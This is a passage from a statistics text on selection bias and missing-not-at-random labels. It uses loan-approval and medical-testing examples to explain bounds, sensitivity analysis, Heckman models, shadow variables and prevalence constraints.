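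Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for starting an analysis from MAR. But it is one case, and only the vote showed which estimate was close. People who tell a pollster "don't know" also aren't selected the way the bank's applicants are, by an officer trying to pick out the likely defaulters.

### What a test for MNAR has to assume

Statisticians have nevertheless published tests of MAR against MNAR. Such a test compares one MNAR model with a simpler model, so its result is only as reliable as the assumption that the MNAR model has the right form.

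Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues (2023), in *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?*, propose a test for image classifiers, which often learn from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. They assume the chance of a label depends only on the class, so that labelled images of sick patients look like unlabelled images of sick patients. The test checks whether a model with a separate labelling rate for each class fits better than a model with one rate for all classes.

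The assumption lets us use the features to estimate how many unlabelled cases belong to each class. Suppose a scan shows a shadow in 80% of tested patients who are sick and 20% of those who are well. If the same rates hold among untested patients and half of them have a shadow, then half of them are sick. But if doctors mostly tested the sick patients who had a shadow, shadows are less common among the untested sick, and the calculation gives the wrong answer.

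The test can also give a false alarm. The clinic that tests everyone over 60 and a random tenth of younger patients has MAR labels. But if older people are more often ill, a model that allows labelling to depend only on illness will fit the age difference in labelling by giving sick patients a higher labelling rate, and the analyst will conclude that the labels are MNAR.

### Bounds without assumptions about the rejected

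Even without knowing the labelling mechanism, the bank can work out which default rates are possible. The rate among all applicants with features x is an average over the approved and the rejected:

P(Y=1|x) = P(Y=1|x,S=1) × P(S=1|x) + P(Y=1|x,S=0) × P(S=0|x)

The bank can estimate every term except P(Y=1|x,S=0), the default rate among the rejected, which must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives

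P(Y=1,S=1|x) ≤ P(Y=1|x) ≤ P(Y=1,S=1|x) + P(S=0|x)

The economist Charles Manski introduced bounds of this kind in 1989. In the loan example, the bounds are 6% (60/1,000) and 40% (6% plus the 34% who were rejected), and every rate in between fits the records equally well.

The width of the range equals the unlabelled share. The range is 5 percentage points wide for a group with a 95% approval rate and 90 points wide for a group with a 10% approval rate. The bounds are therefore widest for the kinds of applicants that the bank rejected most often.

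### Limiting how different the rejected can be

Few people would believe that all 340 rejected applicants would have defaulted, or that none would. A sensitivity analysis replaces these extremes with a limit, and then varies the limit to see how much the answer depends on it. Let G be the largest factor by which the odds of default among the rejected may differ from the odds among the approved, in either direction:

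1/G ≤ odds(Y=1|x,S=0) / odds(Y=1|x,S=1) ≤ G

The odds of default among the approved applicants are 60/600, or 0.1. With G = 2, the odds among the rejected lie between 0.05 and 0.2, which means a default rate between 4.8% and 16.7%. Combining the two groups gives a default rate between 7.6% and 11.7% for all applicants.

| Limit G | Possible default rate, all applicants |
|---|---|
| 1 (MAR) | 9.1% |
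| 2 | 7.6% to 11.7% |
| 3 | 7.1% to 13.8% |
| 5 | 6.7% to 17.3% |
| 7 | 6.5% to 20.0% |
| No limit | 6% to 40% |

The range for G = 2 excludes the true default rate of 20%. Among the rejected, 140 would have defaulted and 200 would have repaid, so their odds of default are 0.7, seven times the odds among the approved. The range includes the true rate only if G is at least 7.

Choosing a value for G means assuming how well the officer could tell future repayers from future defaulters with the same recorded features. In this example, a future repayer's odds of approval are 0.75/0.25 = 3, and those of a future defaulter with the same features are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, one-seventh as high.

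A bank may also assume that its officers did no worse than chance, so that rejected applicants were at least as risky as approved ones with the same x. This raises the lower end of every range to 9.1% but leaves the upper end unchanged.

Papers on the subject usually call the limit Γ (capital gamma), but they measure it on different scales. *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022) compares the chance of selection given the features and the outcome with the chance given the features alone. On that scale, the smallest limit consistent with the truth in the loan example is 2.2. *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* compares odds instead of chances, which makes the smallest limit about 4.5. A Γ of 3 would therefore be large enough on the first scale but too small on the second, so a value has to be converted before it is used on the other scale.

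### Where a value of G could come from

The bank cannot calculate G from its records, for the same reason that it cannot use them to tell MAR from MNAR. Sahoo and colleagues call the choice of their own Γ a key limitation of their work, and suggest two ways to get a sense of how large Γ is.

One is to use the recorded features as a benchmark. Suppose the bank records court judgments, as in the background example, and treats labels as MAR given those judgments. It can then leave out that column and calculate how much the default rates of approved and rejected applicants would differ. The rate would be 12.3% among the approved and 22.9% among the rejected, which corresponds to G = 2.1. The bank could argue that any remaining hidden feature is unlikely to matter more than a court judgment. This argument by analogy would have failed badly in the example of the officer who noticed red flags, where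 G is 7. Lenders may interview applicants because the form leaves out something important.

The other way needs labelled data from two places, such as two hospitals. A developer can train at one, test at the other, and see which values of Γ help. This gives an order of magnitude for differences between those hospitals, but is less informative about patients whom neither hospital labelled.

Experts may know what the hidden information was, even if they can't measure it. In the risk-score paper's example, a caseworker learns of domestic violence in conversation. Such knowledge makes it easier to justify an assumption about the direction of the bias than an exact limit on its size. Outcomes for even a modest random sample of rejected applicants would be better evidence, because the bank could compare the two sets of odds directly.

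### Training against the worst case

Bounds give a range of possible probabilities, but a bank needs a model that outputs one number per applicant. One approach, called distributionally robust optimisation, is to choose the model with the smallest worst-case loss across the populations that the limit allows.

Sahoo and colleagues allow selection to depend on the recorded features in any way, and limit only the part that those features do not explain. At each x, the worst population gives the outcomes with the largest losses Γ times their usual weight and all the others 1/Γ times. With Γ = 2, the worst third count double and the rest count half. Their main theorem turns this search over populations into an ordinary training problem on the labelled cases, which minimises the average of

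L/Γ + (1 − 1/Γ) × a(x) + (Γ − 1/Γ) × max(L − a(x), 0)

where L is the model's usual loss on a case. The function a(x) is the cut-off between the large losses and the rest, and a second neural network learns it at the same time as the model.

Worst-case training limits the loss on the worst population, but it can harm calibration by pulling predictions towards 50%. Under squared error or log loss (a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes), the safest prediction is the value in the allowed range closest to 50%. In the loan example with Γ = 2.2, the population's default rate may be anything from 4.1% to 20%, so the robust prediction is 20%. This is the true rate, because selection had made the learned rate too low and Γ was set at its true value. But worst-case training doesn't identify the direction of the selection bias, so it can also make predictions worse. In the testing example,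 where doctors sought out the sick, the learned risk was 30.8% and the true risk 10%. Training with Γ = 2 would raise the prediction to 50%.

Sahoo and colleagues tested the method on two problems. In the first, they predicted how long 19,571 intensive-care patients would stay in hospital, after resampling the training data so that length of stay affected which patients it included. As they raised Γ from 2 to 16, the squared error rose in the biased population and fell in the original one. A rival method, which limited selection on recorded and hidden features together, improved much less.

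The researchers then trained models to predict an anxiety and depression score using an online American health survey with a response rate of 2–10%, and tested them on a telephone survey with a response rate of 44%. As Γ increased, the loss on the telephone survey fell and then rose. This test is more realistic because the researchers did not design the selection. But the telephone survey had not measured the same score, so they had to estimate it with a conversion formula, and more than half the people contacted had not responded. They could also identify the best Γ only because they had outcomes from the target survey.

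The method also gives extra weight to cases that the model predicts badly, including mislabelled ones. Sahoo and colleagues point out that methods designed to resist corrupted data give such cases less weight, so a developer has to decide whether biased selection or corrupted data is the more likely problem.

*Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* applies worst-case training to a logistic risk score for people who may need help, such as housing. The score predicts what would happen to someone without help, so the people who received help are unlabelled. Training minimises the highest log loss under any reweighting of the labelled people that meets three conditions. First, no one's odds of being labelled may differ from the odds implied by their recorded features by more than a factor of Γ. Second, the reweighted people must have nearly the same mix of features as the full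 population. Third, past decisions must have been, on average, at least as good at finding people in need as decisions based on the recorded features alone, a condition the paper calls historical rationality.

The researchers took 15 public datasets with complete outcomes and created hidden selection of varying strength. For each strength, the table shows the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, using the best of the four limits they tried.

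| Factor by which the outcome changes the odds of a label | Labelled-only model | Robust score | Model with all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden selection) | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| 7.4 | 0.157 | 0.119 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.221 | 0.145 | 0.050 |
| 55 | 0.279 | 0.167 | 0.050 |

At a factor of 7.4, close to the factor of 7 in the loan example, the robust score removed about a third of the excess error. When there was nothing to correct, it did slightly worse than the labelled-only model. Under the strongest selection, its error was 28.9% lower than that of a standard correction that assumes MAR. But its log loss was barely better than that of a model that predicts 50% for everyone, which is expected because the method pulls predictions towards the middle.

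The added conditions helped less consistently. At a factor of 7.4, they reduced the calibration error by 9.8% compared with a method that used only the limit and the correct total weight, but at a factor of 55 that simpler method was slightly better calibrated (error 0.163). Assuming historical rationality can also increase the error if the assumption is false. When the researchers reversed the selection, so that help went to people who needed it less, the error was 0.149 with the condition and 0.111 without it.

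### Comparing two algorithms

The labelled data can sometimes settle whether to replace one algorithm with another, even when the accuracy of both is uncertain. Suppose a bank's current rule predicts default for all 1,000 applicants in the loan example. It is wrong about at least the 600 who repaid. A rule that predicts repayment for everyone is wrong about at most 400, even if every rejected applicant would have defaulted. The second rule therefore makes at least 200 fewer errors, whatever the missing outcomes are.

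*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* generalises this reasoning to algorithms that affect two groups of people. It considers the error rate in each group and the gap between the groups in how often they receive a given decision. An algorithm is on the fairness-accuracy frontier if no other algorithm improves one of these three measures without worsening another. The gap in decisions doesn't depend on outcomes, so missing labels affect only the two error rates.

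To test whether a current algorithm can be improved, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* fills in each missing label with the algorithm's own decision, which counts the algorithm as correct on every unlabelled case. No other set of labels makes it harder to improve on. If the algorithm still falls short of the frontier, a single alternative makes fewer errors in both groups, without widening the gap in decisions between them, whatever the missing labels are. The paper also shows how to construct the alternative with the largest guaranteed improvement.

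The result places no restriction on how people were selected, but it requires labelled cases with both outcomes among people with nearly every combination of features, so it would not cover a group that the bank always rejected. If the labels are MAR, the whole frontier can be estimated as a single surface instead of a range. The work is theoretical so far, and applications to real data are still in preparation. It is not yet known how often actual algorithms fail such a demanding check.

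### An upper bound for medical models

Liu and colleagues bound a medical model's loss in its target population. They address selection of whole patients, for example when a developer has records from one hospital but wants to use the model across a country. They assume that a set of variables fully explains selection, that every kind of patient in the target population has some chance of appearing in the data, and that the loss is never negative.

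The developer must have all the selection variables for the selected patients, but needs full data from the target population for only some of them, such as age and income from a census. For the other variables, means and variances are enough. The bound is the average over selected patients of

w × φ × loss

The weight w corrects for the variables with full target data, as ordinary importance weighting does. The factor φ allows for the variables without it by assuming the worst possible mix of their values. For example, suppose employment status is one of these variables, and a combination of features and outcome describes 12% of unemployed patients, 6% of employed patients and 8% of all patients in the data. Then φ is 12/8 = 1.5 for that combination. A search procedure identifies which variables need this factor.

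In experiments that simulated selection in a large American health database, the bound was at or above the true loss (within a small tolerance) in 97% of cases, against 82% for the best of the ordinary weighting methods. That comparison favours the bound, since the other methods are designed to estimate the true loss itself and should often fall a little below it. On average the bound was 0.06 too high in log loss, while the best weighting method was 0.01 too low. Liu and colleagues also chose prediction tasks in which selection made the loss noticeably worse. In a test with real selection, they compared patients from one Boston hospital with the national database, and the bound was close to the true loss for predicting high blood pressure and diabetes. The bound can be too low when the sample is small or selection is very strong.

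The bound helps when selection depended on variables that the developer has on file but the model does not use. It would not have helped with the loan officer's red flags, because nobody recorded them.

### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Liu and colleagues criticise earlier approaches to hidden selection because their limits are ad hoc and their bounds can be very loose. For example, knowing only that a probability is between 6% and 40% is little help to a bank that has to set an interest rate.

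Still, the width shows how much a precise estimate depends on assumptions. The bank's estimate of 9.1%, with a confidence interval of roughly 7–11%, uses the same records as the range of 6–40% and adds only the assumption that rejected applicants resemble approved ones. Similarly, the medical bound is tighter because it assumes that the developer has recorded everything that drove selection. Both assumptions may be reasonable, but they do not come from the data.

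A wide range can also be enough for a decision. If the bank profits from any group with a default rate below 45%, it can lend to these applicants without knowing anything about the officer. If it needs a rate below 15%, the decision depends on whether G is less than 3.6, the value at which the upper bound reaches 15%. The bank can then ask whether its officers could have been that good at spotting future defaulters, which is easier to discuss than the default rate of people who never had a loan.

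## Assumptions that restore a single estimate

The bank's records are consistent with any default rate from 6% to 40%. To get a single figure, the bank must assume something about how its officers' decisions relate to repayment. MAR is one such assumption, and it gives 9.1%. Other assumptions also give a single figure but allow the labels to be MNAR.

### Heckman's selection model

Heckman's model has one equation for selection and another for the outcome. In the wage example, a woman works if zγ + v is above zero, and her wage is xβ + e. The features that affect wages are in x, and those that affect whether she works are in z, which normally includes everything in x. The errors v and e stand for everything the researcher did not record. Heckman assumed that they follow a joint normal distribution with standard deviations of 1 for v and σ for e, and a correlation of ρ. If ρ is positive, women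 with unrecorded reasons to work also tend to earn more than xβ.

Under these assumptions, the average wage among women who work is

E(Y|x,z,S=1) = xβ + ρσ × λ(zγ), where λ(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t)

φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Their ratio λ, the inverse Mills ratio, is the average of v among women with those features who work. If a woman's features give her a 90% chance of working, the fact that she works reveals little about her, and λ is 0.195. If they give her only a 10% chance, she probably has strong hidden reasons to work, and λ is 1.75. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = £4 an hour, selection raises the average observed wage by 39p in the first group and by £3.51 in the second.

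*On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (Mai and Wu, 2023) describes the usual two-step procedure. The researcher first fits a probit regression to everyone in the data, modelling the chance of working as Φ(zγ), and uses it to calculate λ for each woman who works. The second step adds λ to the wage regression as an extra feature, whose coefficient estimates ρσ. To predict wages for all women, the researcher then uses xβ without λ.

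Default is a yes-or-no outcome, and the second step does not carry over to models of such outcomes, because the correction term is no longer the inverse Mills ratio. The usual replacement is the bivariate probit, which *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* (2023) traces to Van de Ven and Van Praag in 1981. An applicant defaults if xβ + e is above zero and gets a loan if zγ + v is above zero, and both errors have a standard deviation of 1. This gives

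P(Y=1|x) = Φ(xβ)

P(Y=1|x,z,S=1) = Φ2(xβ, zγ; ρ) / Φ(zγ)

where Φ2 is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below the stated values. If ρ is 0, Φ2 is the product of Φ(xβ) and Φ(zγ), so the two probabilities agree and the labels are MAR. If ρ is negative, applicants with hidden reasons to default are less likely to get a loan, and the labelled rate is too low. The bank estimates β, γ and ρ together, by finding the values that make its approvals, rejections and defaults most probable.

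### What determines the correlation

Within a single group of applicants, the records cannot determine ρ. A default rate of 20% with ρ = −0.61 reproduces the 660 approvals and 60 defaults of the loan example, but so does a default rate of 9.1% with ρ = 0.

A selection instrument can distinguish between these two explanations. It is a variable that changes the chance of a label but is unrelated to the outcome among cases with the same features. Suppose that in some months the bank has extra money to lend and approves 900 of every 1,000 such applicants instead of 660, although the applicants are no different.

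| | Approved | Defaults if ρ = 0 | Defaults if ρ = −0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 660 | 60 | 60 |
| Month with extra money | 900 | 82 | 139 |

If the officers have no useful hidden information, the default rate among approved applicants stays at 9.1% no matter how many they approve. If they do have such information, the extra loans go to riskier people and the rate rises to about 15%. Differences in how often judges release defendants provide a similar instrument in the courts.

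Even in the months with extra money, 100 applicants in 1,000 get no loan, so the records alone put the default rate between 13.9% and 23.9%. The estimate of 20% within that range still depends on assuming that the errors are normally distributed.

An instrument fails if it is related to the outcome. For example, if the bank has more money when the economy is booming, applicants may also be safer in those months, so the instrument would be related to default. *Distribution Regression with Sample Selection* (2018) adds a less familiar condition, that the link between the hidden causes of selection and those of the outcome must not change with the instrument. The bank would break this condition if it handled the extra loans by hiring inexperienced officers who were worse at spotting future defaulters.

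Without an instrument, ρ has to be estimated from the shape of the model's equations alone. Suppose the only feature is whether the applicant owns a home. The bank observes an approval rate and a default rate for owners and the same two rates for everyone else, four in total. The model has two equations, each with an intercept and a coefficient, so with ρ there are five unknowns. *Estimation in a Generalization of Bivariate Probit Models with Dummy Endogenous Regressors* (2018) proves that a closely related model has no unique solution in this situation, and notes that Heckman's original model fails in the same way.

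If the feature is income in three bands, with a straight-line effect on both approval and default, there are six observed rates and still five unknowns. The model now has a solution, but only because of the straight-line assumption. In Heckman's version, the solution depends on the slight curvature of λ. As the chance of selection rises from 31% to 50% to 69%, λ falls from 1.14 to 0.80 to 0.51, and a regression can hardly distinguish this from a straight-line effect of the features themselves. *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes* therefore treats an instrument as necessary in samples of realistic size, although in theory the model works without one.

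Econometricians keep looking for methods that don't need an instrument because credible instruments are hard to find, as *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) points out. That paper also drops the assumption of a normal distribution, but keeps a linear equation for the outcome. *Point-Identifying Semiparametric Sample Selection Models with No Excluded Variable* (2025) similarly uses the fact that the chance of selection may depend on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome does. The method fails if that chance depends only on a weighted sum of the features, as it does in Heckman's selection equation. *Poisson Regression under Multivariate Sample Selection* (2026), which models counts, keeps the assumption of a normal distribution and requires continuous features. All of these results rely on assumptions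 about the form of an equation, and a bank that uses a flexible classifier usually does so because it does not trust such assumptions.

Mai and Wu propose choosing the instrument from the data. Their method, Heckman-FA, starts with all the features that predict selection and learns which to leave out of the outcome equation, scoring each choice by the model's fit and the estimated correlation. But the fit is measured on labelled cases, which can't confirm that a feature is unrelated to the outcome in the full population. The choice matters because Heckman-type models without a valid instrument did worse than an ordinary regression on the labelled cases in a simulation that Mai and Wu cite.

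### BiasCorr, a machine-learning descendant

Mai, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-at-Random Sample Selection Bias*, adapted this approach for classifiers. They began with a method by the econometrician William Greene, which replaces the probit outcome equation with a logistic regression that has its own normal error, correlated with the error in selection. They objected that unlabelled cases do not contribute directly to the outcome coefficients in Greene's method. (They do contribute indirectly, since they help to determine the selection equation and the correlation.)

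The BiasCorr algorithm trains one model on the labelled cases to predict the missing labels. A second model estimates each case's chance of having a label. BiasCorr then gives every unlabelled case its predicted label and a partial selection value, which is the average estimated chance among unlabelled cases. It fits Greene's model to the resulting data.

Mai and colleagues tested BiasCorr on three public datasets. The tasks were to predict whether someone worked for the government or a private employer, whether a borrower was a good risk, and whether someone used benzodiazepines. The table gives the percentage of test cases classified correctly, with the range across four versions of BiasCorr.

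| | Employer | Credit | Drug use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all labels | 86.6 | 72.7 | 69.1 |
| Logistic regression, labelled cases only | 62.4 | 69.3 | 66.8 |
| Greene's method | 62.9 | 69.7 | 66.7 |
| Weighting by the chance of a label | 71.9 | 70.1 | 67.4 |
| Weighting plus guessed labels | 85.2 | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| BiasCorr | 69.8–85.8 | 71.0–71.6 | 67.4–69.2 |

BiasCorr beat Greene's method everywhere, but modelling the hidden correlation may have contributed little to the improvement. On the employer data, the two versions of BiasCorr that guessed labels with a neural network scored nearly 86%, while the two that used logistic regression scored about 70%. The method in the fifth row, which also guesses labels but ignores the correlation, scored within a point of the best version.

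The experiments also did not test hidden selection, because whether a person had a label depended on a cut-off on a single recorded feature. In the employer data, only people with more than 12 years of education had labels. The other two datasets used cut-offs on length of employment and a personality score. Nobody on the wrong side of a cut-off had a label, so overlap failed and success depended on how well a model extrapolated. Mai and colleagues reported accuracy but not calibration. Tests of Heckman-type models on loans granted at random are more informative about lending.

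### Shadow variables

A selection instrument affects labelling but not the outcome, whereas a shadow variable predicts the outcome but is independent of labelling given the outcome and the recorded features.

Suppose that, after making its decisions, the bank buys data on late phone bills for all 1,000 applicants in the loan example. Late payers default more often. The officers never saw the data, and we assume that future defaulters were equally likely to be approved whether or not they had a late bill. We assume the same for future repayers.

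| | Applicants | Approved and defaulted | Approved and repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late phone bill | 280 | 36 | 120 |
| No late phone bill | 720 | 24 | 480 |

Let a be the number of future defaulters in the population for each one approved, and b the same for repayers. The assumption means that a and b are the same in both rows, and each row must add up to its number of applicants:

36a + 120b = 280

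24a + 480b = 720

Multiplying the first equation by 4 and subtracting the second gives 120a = 400, so a = 3.33 and b = 1.33. The officers therefore approved 1/3.33 = 30% of future defaulters and 1/1.33 = 75% of future repayers. The 60 defaulters who got loans represent 60 × 3.33 = 200 defaulters in the population, which gives the true default rate of 20%.

The calculation works because the bank approved only 56% of applicants with a late phone bill (156 of 280), compared with 70% of the others. If the officers couldn't respond to the phone bills or to anything connected with them except repayment, the only explanation for this gap is that they rejected future defaulters more often.

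If the officers saw the phone bills, marked people down for a late one, and had no other useful information, the labels would be MAR given the phone bills. The default rates of 23.1% and 4.8% among approved applicants would then hold for everyone in each row, which gives 99 defaulters in 1,000, or 9.9%. The same table is consistent with both 9.9% and 20%, and which estimate is right depends on what the officers knew.

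A shadow variable must also predict the outcome well. If late phone bills had no relation to default, the two equations would be multiples of each other and would have no unique solution. If the relation is weak, small chance differences in who is approved can make the estimate unusable. Suppose 30% of future defaulters and 28% of future repayers have a late bill. The equations still give the right answer if approvals follow the two rates exactly. But if four more repayers with a late bill happen to be approved, and four fewer without one, the solution for a is negative, which is impossible. In the original example, the same change moves the estimated default rate only from 20% to 18.6%.

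### Why banks rarely have a usable shadow variable

Statisticians have usually treated the link between a shadow variable and the outcome as either present or absent. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, studies what happens as the link weakens. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, once the link is weaker than roughly one over the square root of the sample size, a valid confidence set for the strength of the hidden selection has no upper or lower limit, so the analyst can see that the data are uninformative. For some continuous outcomes, however, the computation breaks down before it reaches the true end of the set, and the software may report a meaningless finite interval.

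Ordinary confidence intervals, based on a standard error, do not reveal the problem either. In Bücker's simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value only 89–92% of the time when the link weakened as the sample grew. Coverage did not improve with 16 times as much data.

Bücker then re-examined a 2013 credit study he had co-written. A German bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of the accepted applicants defaulted. The study used the number of months at the current address as its shadow variable, because it had the least significant effect on acceptance of the 13 recorded characteristics (p = 0.94). Nobody had checked whether it also predicted default. Bücker reproduced the original results almost exactly and found that months at the current address did not predict default. The test statistic was 0.33, and a usable instrument conventionally needs at least 10.

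The study had estimated that, at the same recorded characteristics, the odds of acceptance were 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one. Bücker's 95% set for this ratio runs from 1.6 to about 630,000. The ratio is the same quantity as the sensitivity analysis's limit G, which was 7 in the loan example. If the bank in that example knew only that its officers favoured good risks by a factor between 1.6 and 630,000, the default rate could be anything from 10.7% to 40%.

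Even this set may be too narrow or too wide. Bücker calculated it from the likelihood, using a method that is not generally valid when the shadow variable is weak. He has not established how often such sets contain the true value, and does not claim that 95% of them do. He puts more trust in the shape of the likelihood, which flattens out in one direction. As a result, whether the set has a lower limit depends on the confidence level the analyst picks, and the 99% set has none.

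The data were also weak because the bank accepted 63.4% of existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones, so a few accepted new customers had to represent many rejected ones. After weighting by the study's estimates, the 4,000 repayment records carried about as much information as 154 equally weighted ones.

No other characteristic would have done better. Four of the 13 had no detectable effect on acceptance, but none predicted default well. Their highest test statistic was 3.0, below the minimum of 10. Only the credit bureau score passed that minimum, with 16.8, but it was also one of the strongest predictors of acceptance.

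Bücker ran the same check on Lending Club, an American online lender that publishes its declined applications. In 2014 it received about 1.84 million applications and funded 223,102, of which 41,161 defaulted. All six characteristics recorded for both funded and declined applications were related to funding. The credit score was the best predictor of default, but by Bücker's measure it affected funding about five times as strongly. This difference depended on allowing for the lender's minimum score of about 660. When Bücker entered the score as a straight-line effect, which can't represent a cut-off, it looked almost equally related to funding and default.

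These checks can't prove that a characteristic is invalid. Rejected applicants have no observed outcome, so the checks measure the characteristic's relation to acceptance without holding the outcome fixed. A valid shadow variable will therefore appear related to acceptance, as the phone bills do in the example above (56% against 70%). In Bücker's simulations, valid shadow variables also showed strong apparent effects on acceptance.

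A theorem in the same paper gives a more general reason for doubt. Suppose a bank scores applicants with the model that best predicts default, among all models of a certain type. Suppose also that acceptance depends only on the score and pure chance, and that a higher score always makes acceptance more likely. Any characteristic that helps this type of model predict default then changes the score, and therefore the likelihood of acceptance. A shadow variable must not affect acceptance in this way, so no such characteristic can be a shadow variable.

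If the theorem's conditions hold exactly, the labels are MAR given everything in the score, so an analyst who has all the score's inputs doesn't need a shadow variable. The theorem is useful to analysts who lack some of them. It doesn't cover information the bank lacked when it decided, such as the phone bills. To serve as a shadow variable, that information must have no connection with what the officers noticed, except through repayment.

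Bücker suggests looking for characteristics that predict default in a way the bank's model cannot represent. For example, both very low and very high values of a characteristic may be risky, while the bank's scorecard allows only a straight-line effect. In a simulation, the squared value of such a characteristic predicted default well and had almost no relation to acceptance. But a characteristic was unsuitable if the scorecard captured even part of its effect. When Bücker weakened the straight-line effect, the characteristic became less predictive of default and less related to acceptance in the same proportion, so it was no more useful than before. An analyst may also find suitable characteristics if the outcome of interest or the population differs from the one the scorecard was built for. But to recognise an effect that the scorecard missed, the analyst has to know something about default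 among all applicants, which is what the shadow variable was supposed to reveal.

Bücker instead assumed only a limit on hidden selection and checked which of the scorecard's conclusions still held. He used the 5,908 existing customers and the nine coefficients that were statistically significant among accepted applicants. Even with no hidden selection, three of the nine were no longer significant when the target became all existing customers who applied, because the data are less informative about the rejected ones. He then allowed good risks to be up to 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as bad risks with the same characteristics. Five of the nine estimates kept their sign throughout the resulting range, but after allowing for sampling error only one did, the coefficient for the lowest credit bureau class. Bücker has not verified on the bank's data every condition that the confidence sets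 behind this result require. The 1.65 limit is a strong assumption for a bank whose estimated ratio was 939, yet even that small amount of hidden selection left the signs of most of the nine coefficients uncertain.

### Known disease rates and other domain constraints

Doctors often have an estimate of how common an outcome is in the whole population, which lenders lack. In the earlier testing example, doctors tested 260 of 1,000 patients and found 80 cases. If a disease registry shows that 10% of such patients have the disease, there must be 20 more cases among the 740 untested patients, a rate of 2.7%. This calculation requires no assumption about how the doctors chose whom to test.

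That is enough for an average, but a model needs a risk for each kind of patient. The registry figure doesn't show whether the 20 missed cases are mostly old or mostly young. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, combine such facts with a model of how doctors choose whom to test. Each patient has a risk score r, which is a weighted sum of recorded features plus a hidden part u:

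r = xβ + u

P(Y=1) = sigmoid(r)

P(S=1) = sigmoid(αr + xδ)

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability, as in logistic regression. A larger α means testing follows risk more closely, and δ captures other influences on testing, such as an age rule or poor access to care. Because u affects both who has the disease and who gets tested, the labels are MNAR. Balachandar and colleagues prove that Heckman's model is a special case of this one, with a numeric outcome, normal errors and a probit equation for testing.

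The model has two additional constraints. The prevalence constraint fixes the average of Y in the population. The expertise constraint sets some entries of δ to zero, so those features affect testing only through risk. For example, a patient's height may slightly affect the risk of cancer, but doctors would not consider it for any other reason when deciding whether to test.

The expertise constraint resembles a shadow variable but conditions on risk instead of the outcome. A shadow variable must be unrelated to testing once the outcome is known, whereas a feature such as height need only be unrelated to testing once the risk is known. A doctor who judges risk well will take every relevant feature into account. The expertise constraint assumes this behaviour, which rules out shadow variables for the reason Bücker gives. However, the constraint requires stronger modelling assumptions, because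 nobody observes the risk score and its form has to be right.

The model is Bayesian, so it produces a probability distribution for each unknown quantity, given the data. Balachandar and colleagues show that fixing one unknown never increases the variance of another, on average. This follows from a standard identity:

Var(θ) = E[Var(θ|c)] + Var(E[θ|c])

Here c is the quantity that the constraint fixes and θ is any other quantity. The last term can't be negative, so the expected variance of θ after fixing c is no larger than before, and it is smaller whenever the best estimate of θ depends on c. This expectation is taken over values of c that are plausible under the model. If the constraint is false, the estimate of θ may be wrong even though it is more precise.

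For yes-or-no outcomes, the researchers relied on 200 simulated datasets. Each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate, although the expertise constraint did not improve the accuracy of the estimated spread of u. The data came from the same model that the researchers fitted, so the simulations show what the constraints add when the rest of the model is correct.

The case study used records of 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. Over ten years, 51% had a mammogram, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer. The researchers set the rate for all the women at 2%, based on national statistics. These rounded figures imply a rate of about 1% among untested women. The implied rate is sensitive to the national figure because tested women account for most of the 2%. If the true overall rate were 1.8%, the rate among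 untested women would be a little over 0.5%.

Without the prevalence constraint, the estimated risk of breast cancer rose with age and then fell, contrary to what is known about the disease. British women are normally invited for screening from the age of 50, so those who have a mammogram much younger tend to have a particular reason, and their diagnosis rate is high for their age. With the constraint, the model could no longer assign the same high risk to young women who had not been tested, and the estimated risk rose with age.

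Balachandar and colleagues checked the model's risk predictions against diagnoses in both tested and untested women. Among tested women, 6.0% of those in the highest fifth of predicted risk had a diagnosis, compared with 1.8% in the lowest fifth. Among untested women who attended a later visit, the figures for the follow-up period were 4.1% and 1.6%. The AUC was 0.63 in both groups, similar to that of established models with comparable inputs. The model's estimates of u were also associated with family history of breast cancer, which the model had not been given. Of the women with the highest estimates, 15.6% had a family history, compared with 7.5% of those with the lowest.

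The model also estimated that women at high genetic risk had fewer tests than their risk warranted, perhaps because their doctors did not have the genetic results. That conclusion depends on the assumption that features such as height and previous biopsies affect testing only through risk.

These checks support the model's ranking of women more than its probabilities. Women who came back for a later visit may differ from those who did not, and a cancer found at that visit may have developed after the ten years the model covers. The estimated overall risk among untested women comes from the 2% the researchers supplied, so its accuracy depends on how well national statistics describe the volunteers in the database.

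## Experiments in which researchers hide known labels

Nobody knows which of the untested women in the UK Biobank had breast cancer, so Balachandar and colleagues could check their model only against later diagnoses. Researchers can avoid this problem by starting with a dataset in which they know every label. They hide some labels according to a rule they choose, train a model on the rest, and score its predictions against the hidden labels.

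When researchers choose the rule for hiding labels, a method may do well only because that rule fits its assumptions. The conclusions an experiment can support depend on whether its rule used the label, the recorded features or unrecorded information. Zadrozny's census experiment, for example, did not test the effect of unrecorded information, because its rule used only recorded age.

### How pseudo-labels amplify the bias

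Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled cases and many unlabelled ones. A common technique is to train on the labelled cases, predict labels for the others, and add the most confident predictions, called pseudo-labels, to the training data as if they were real labels.

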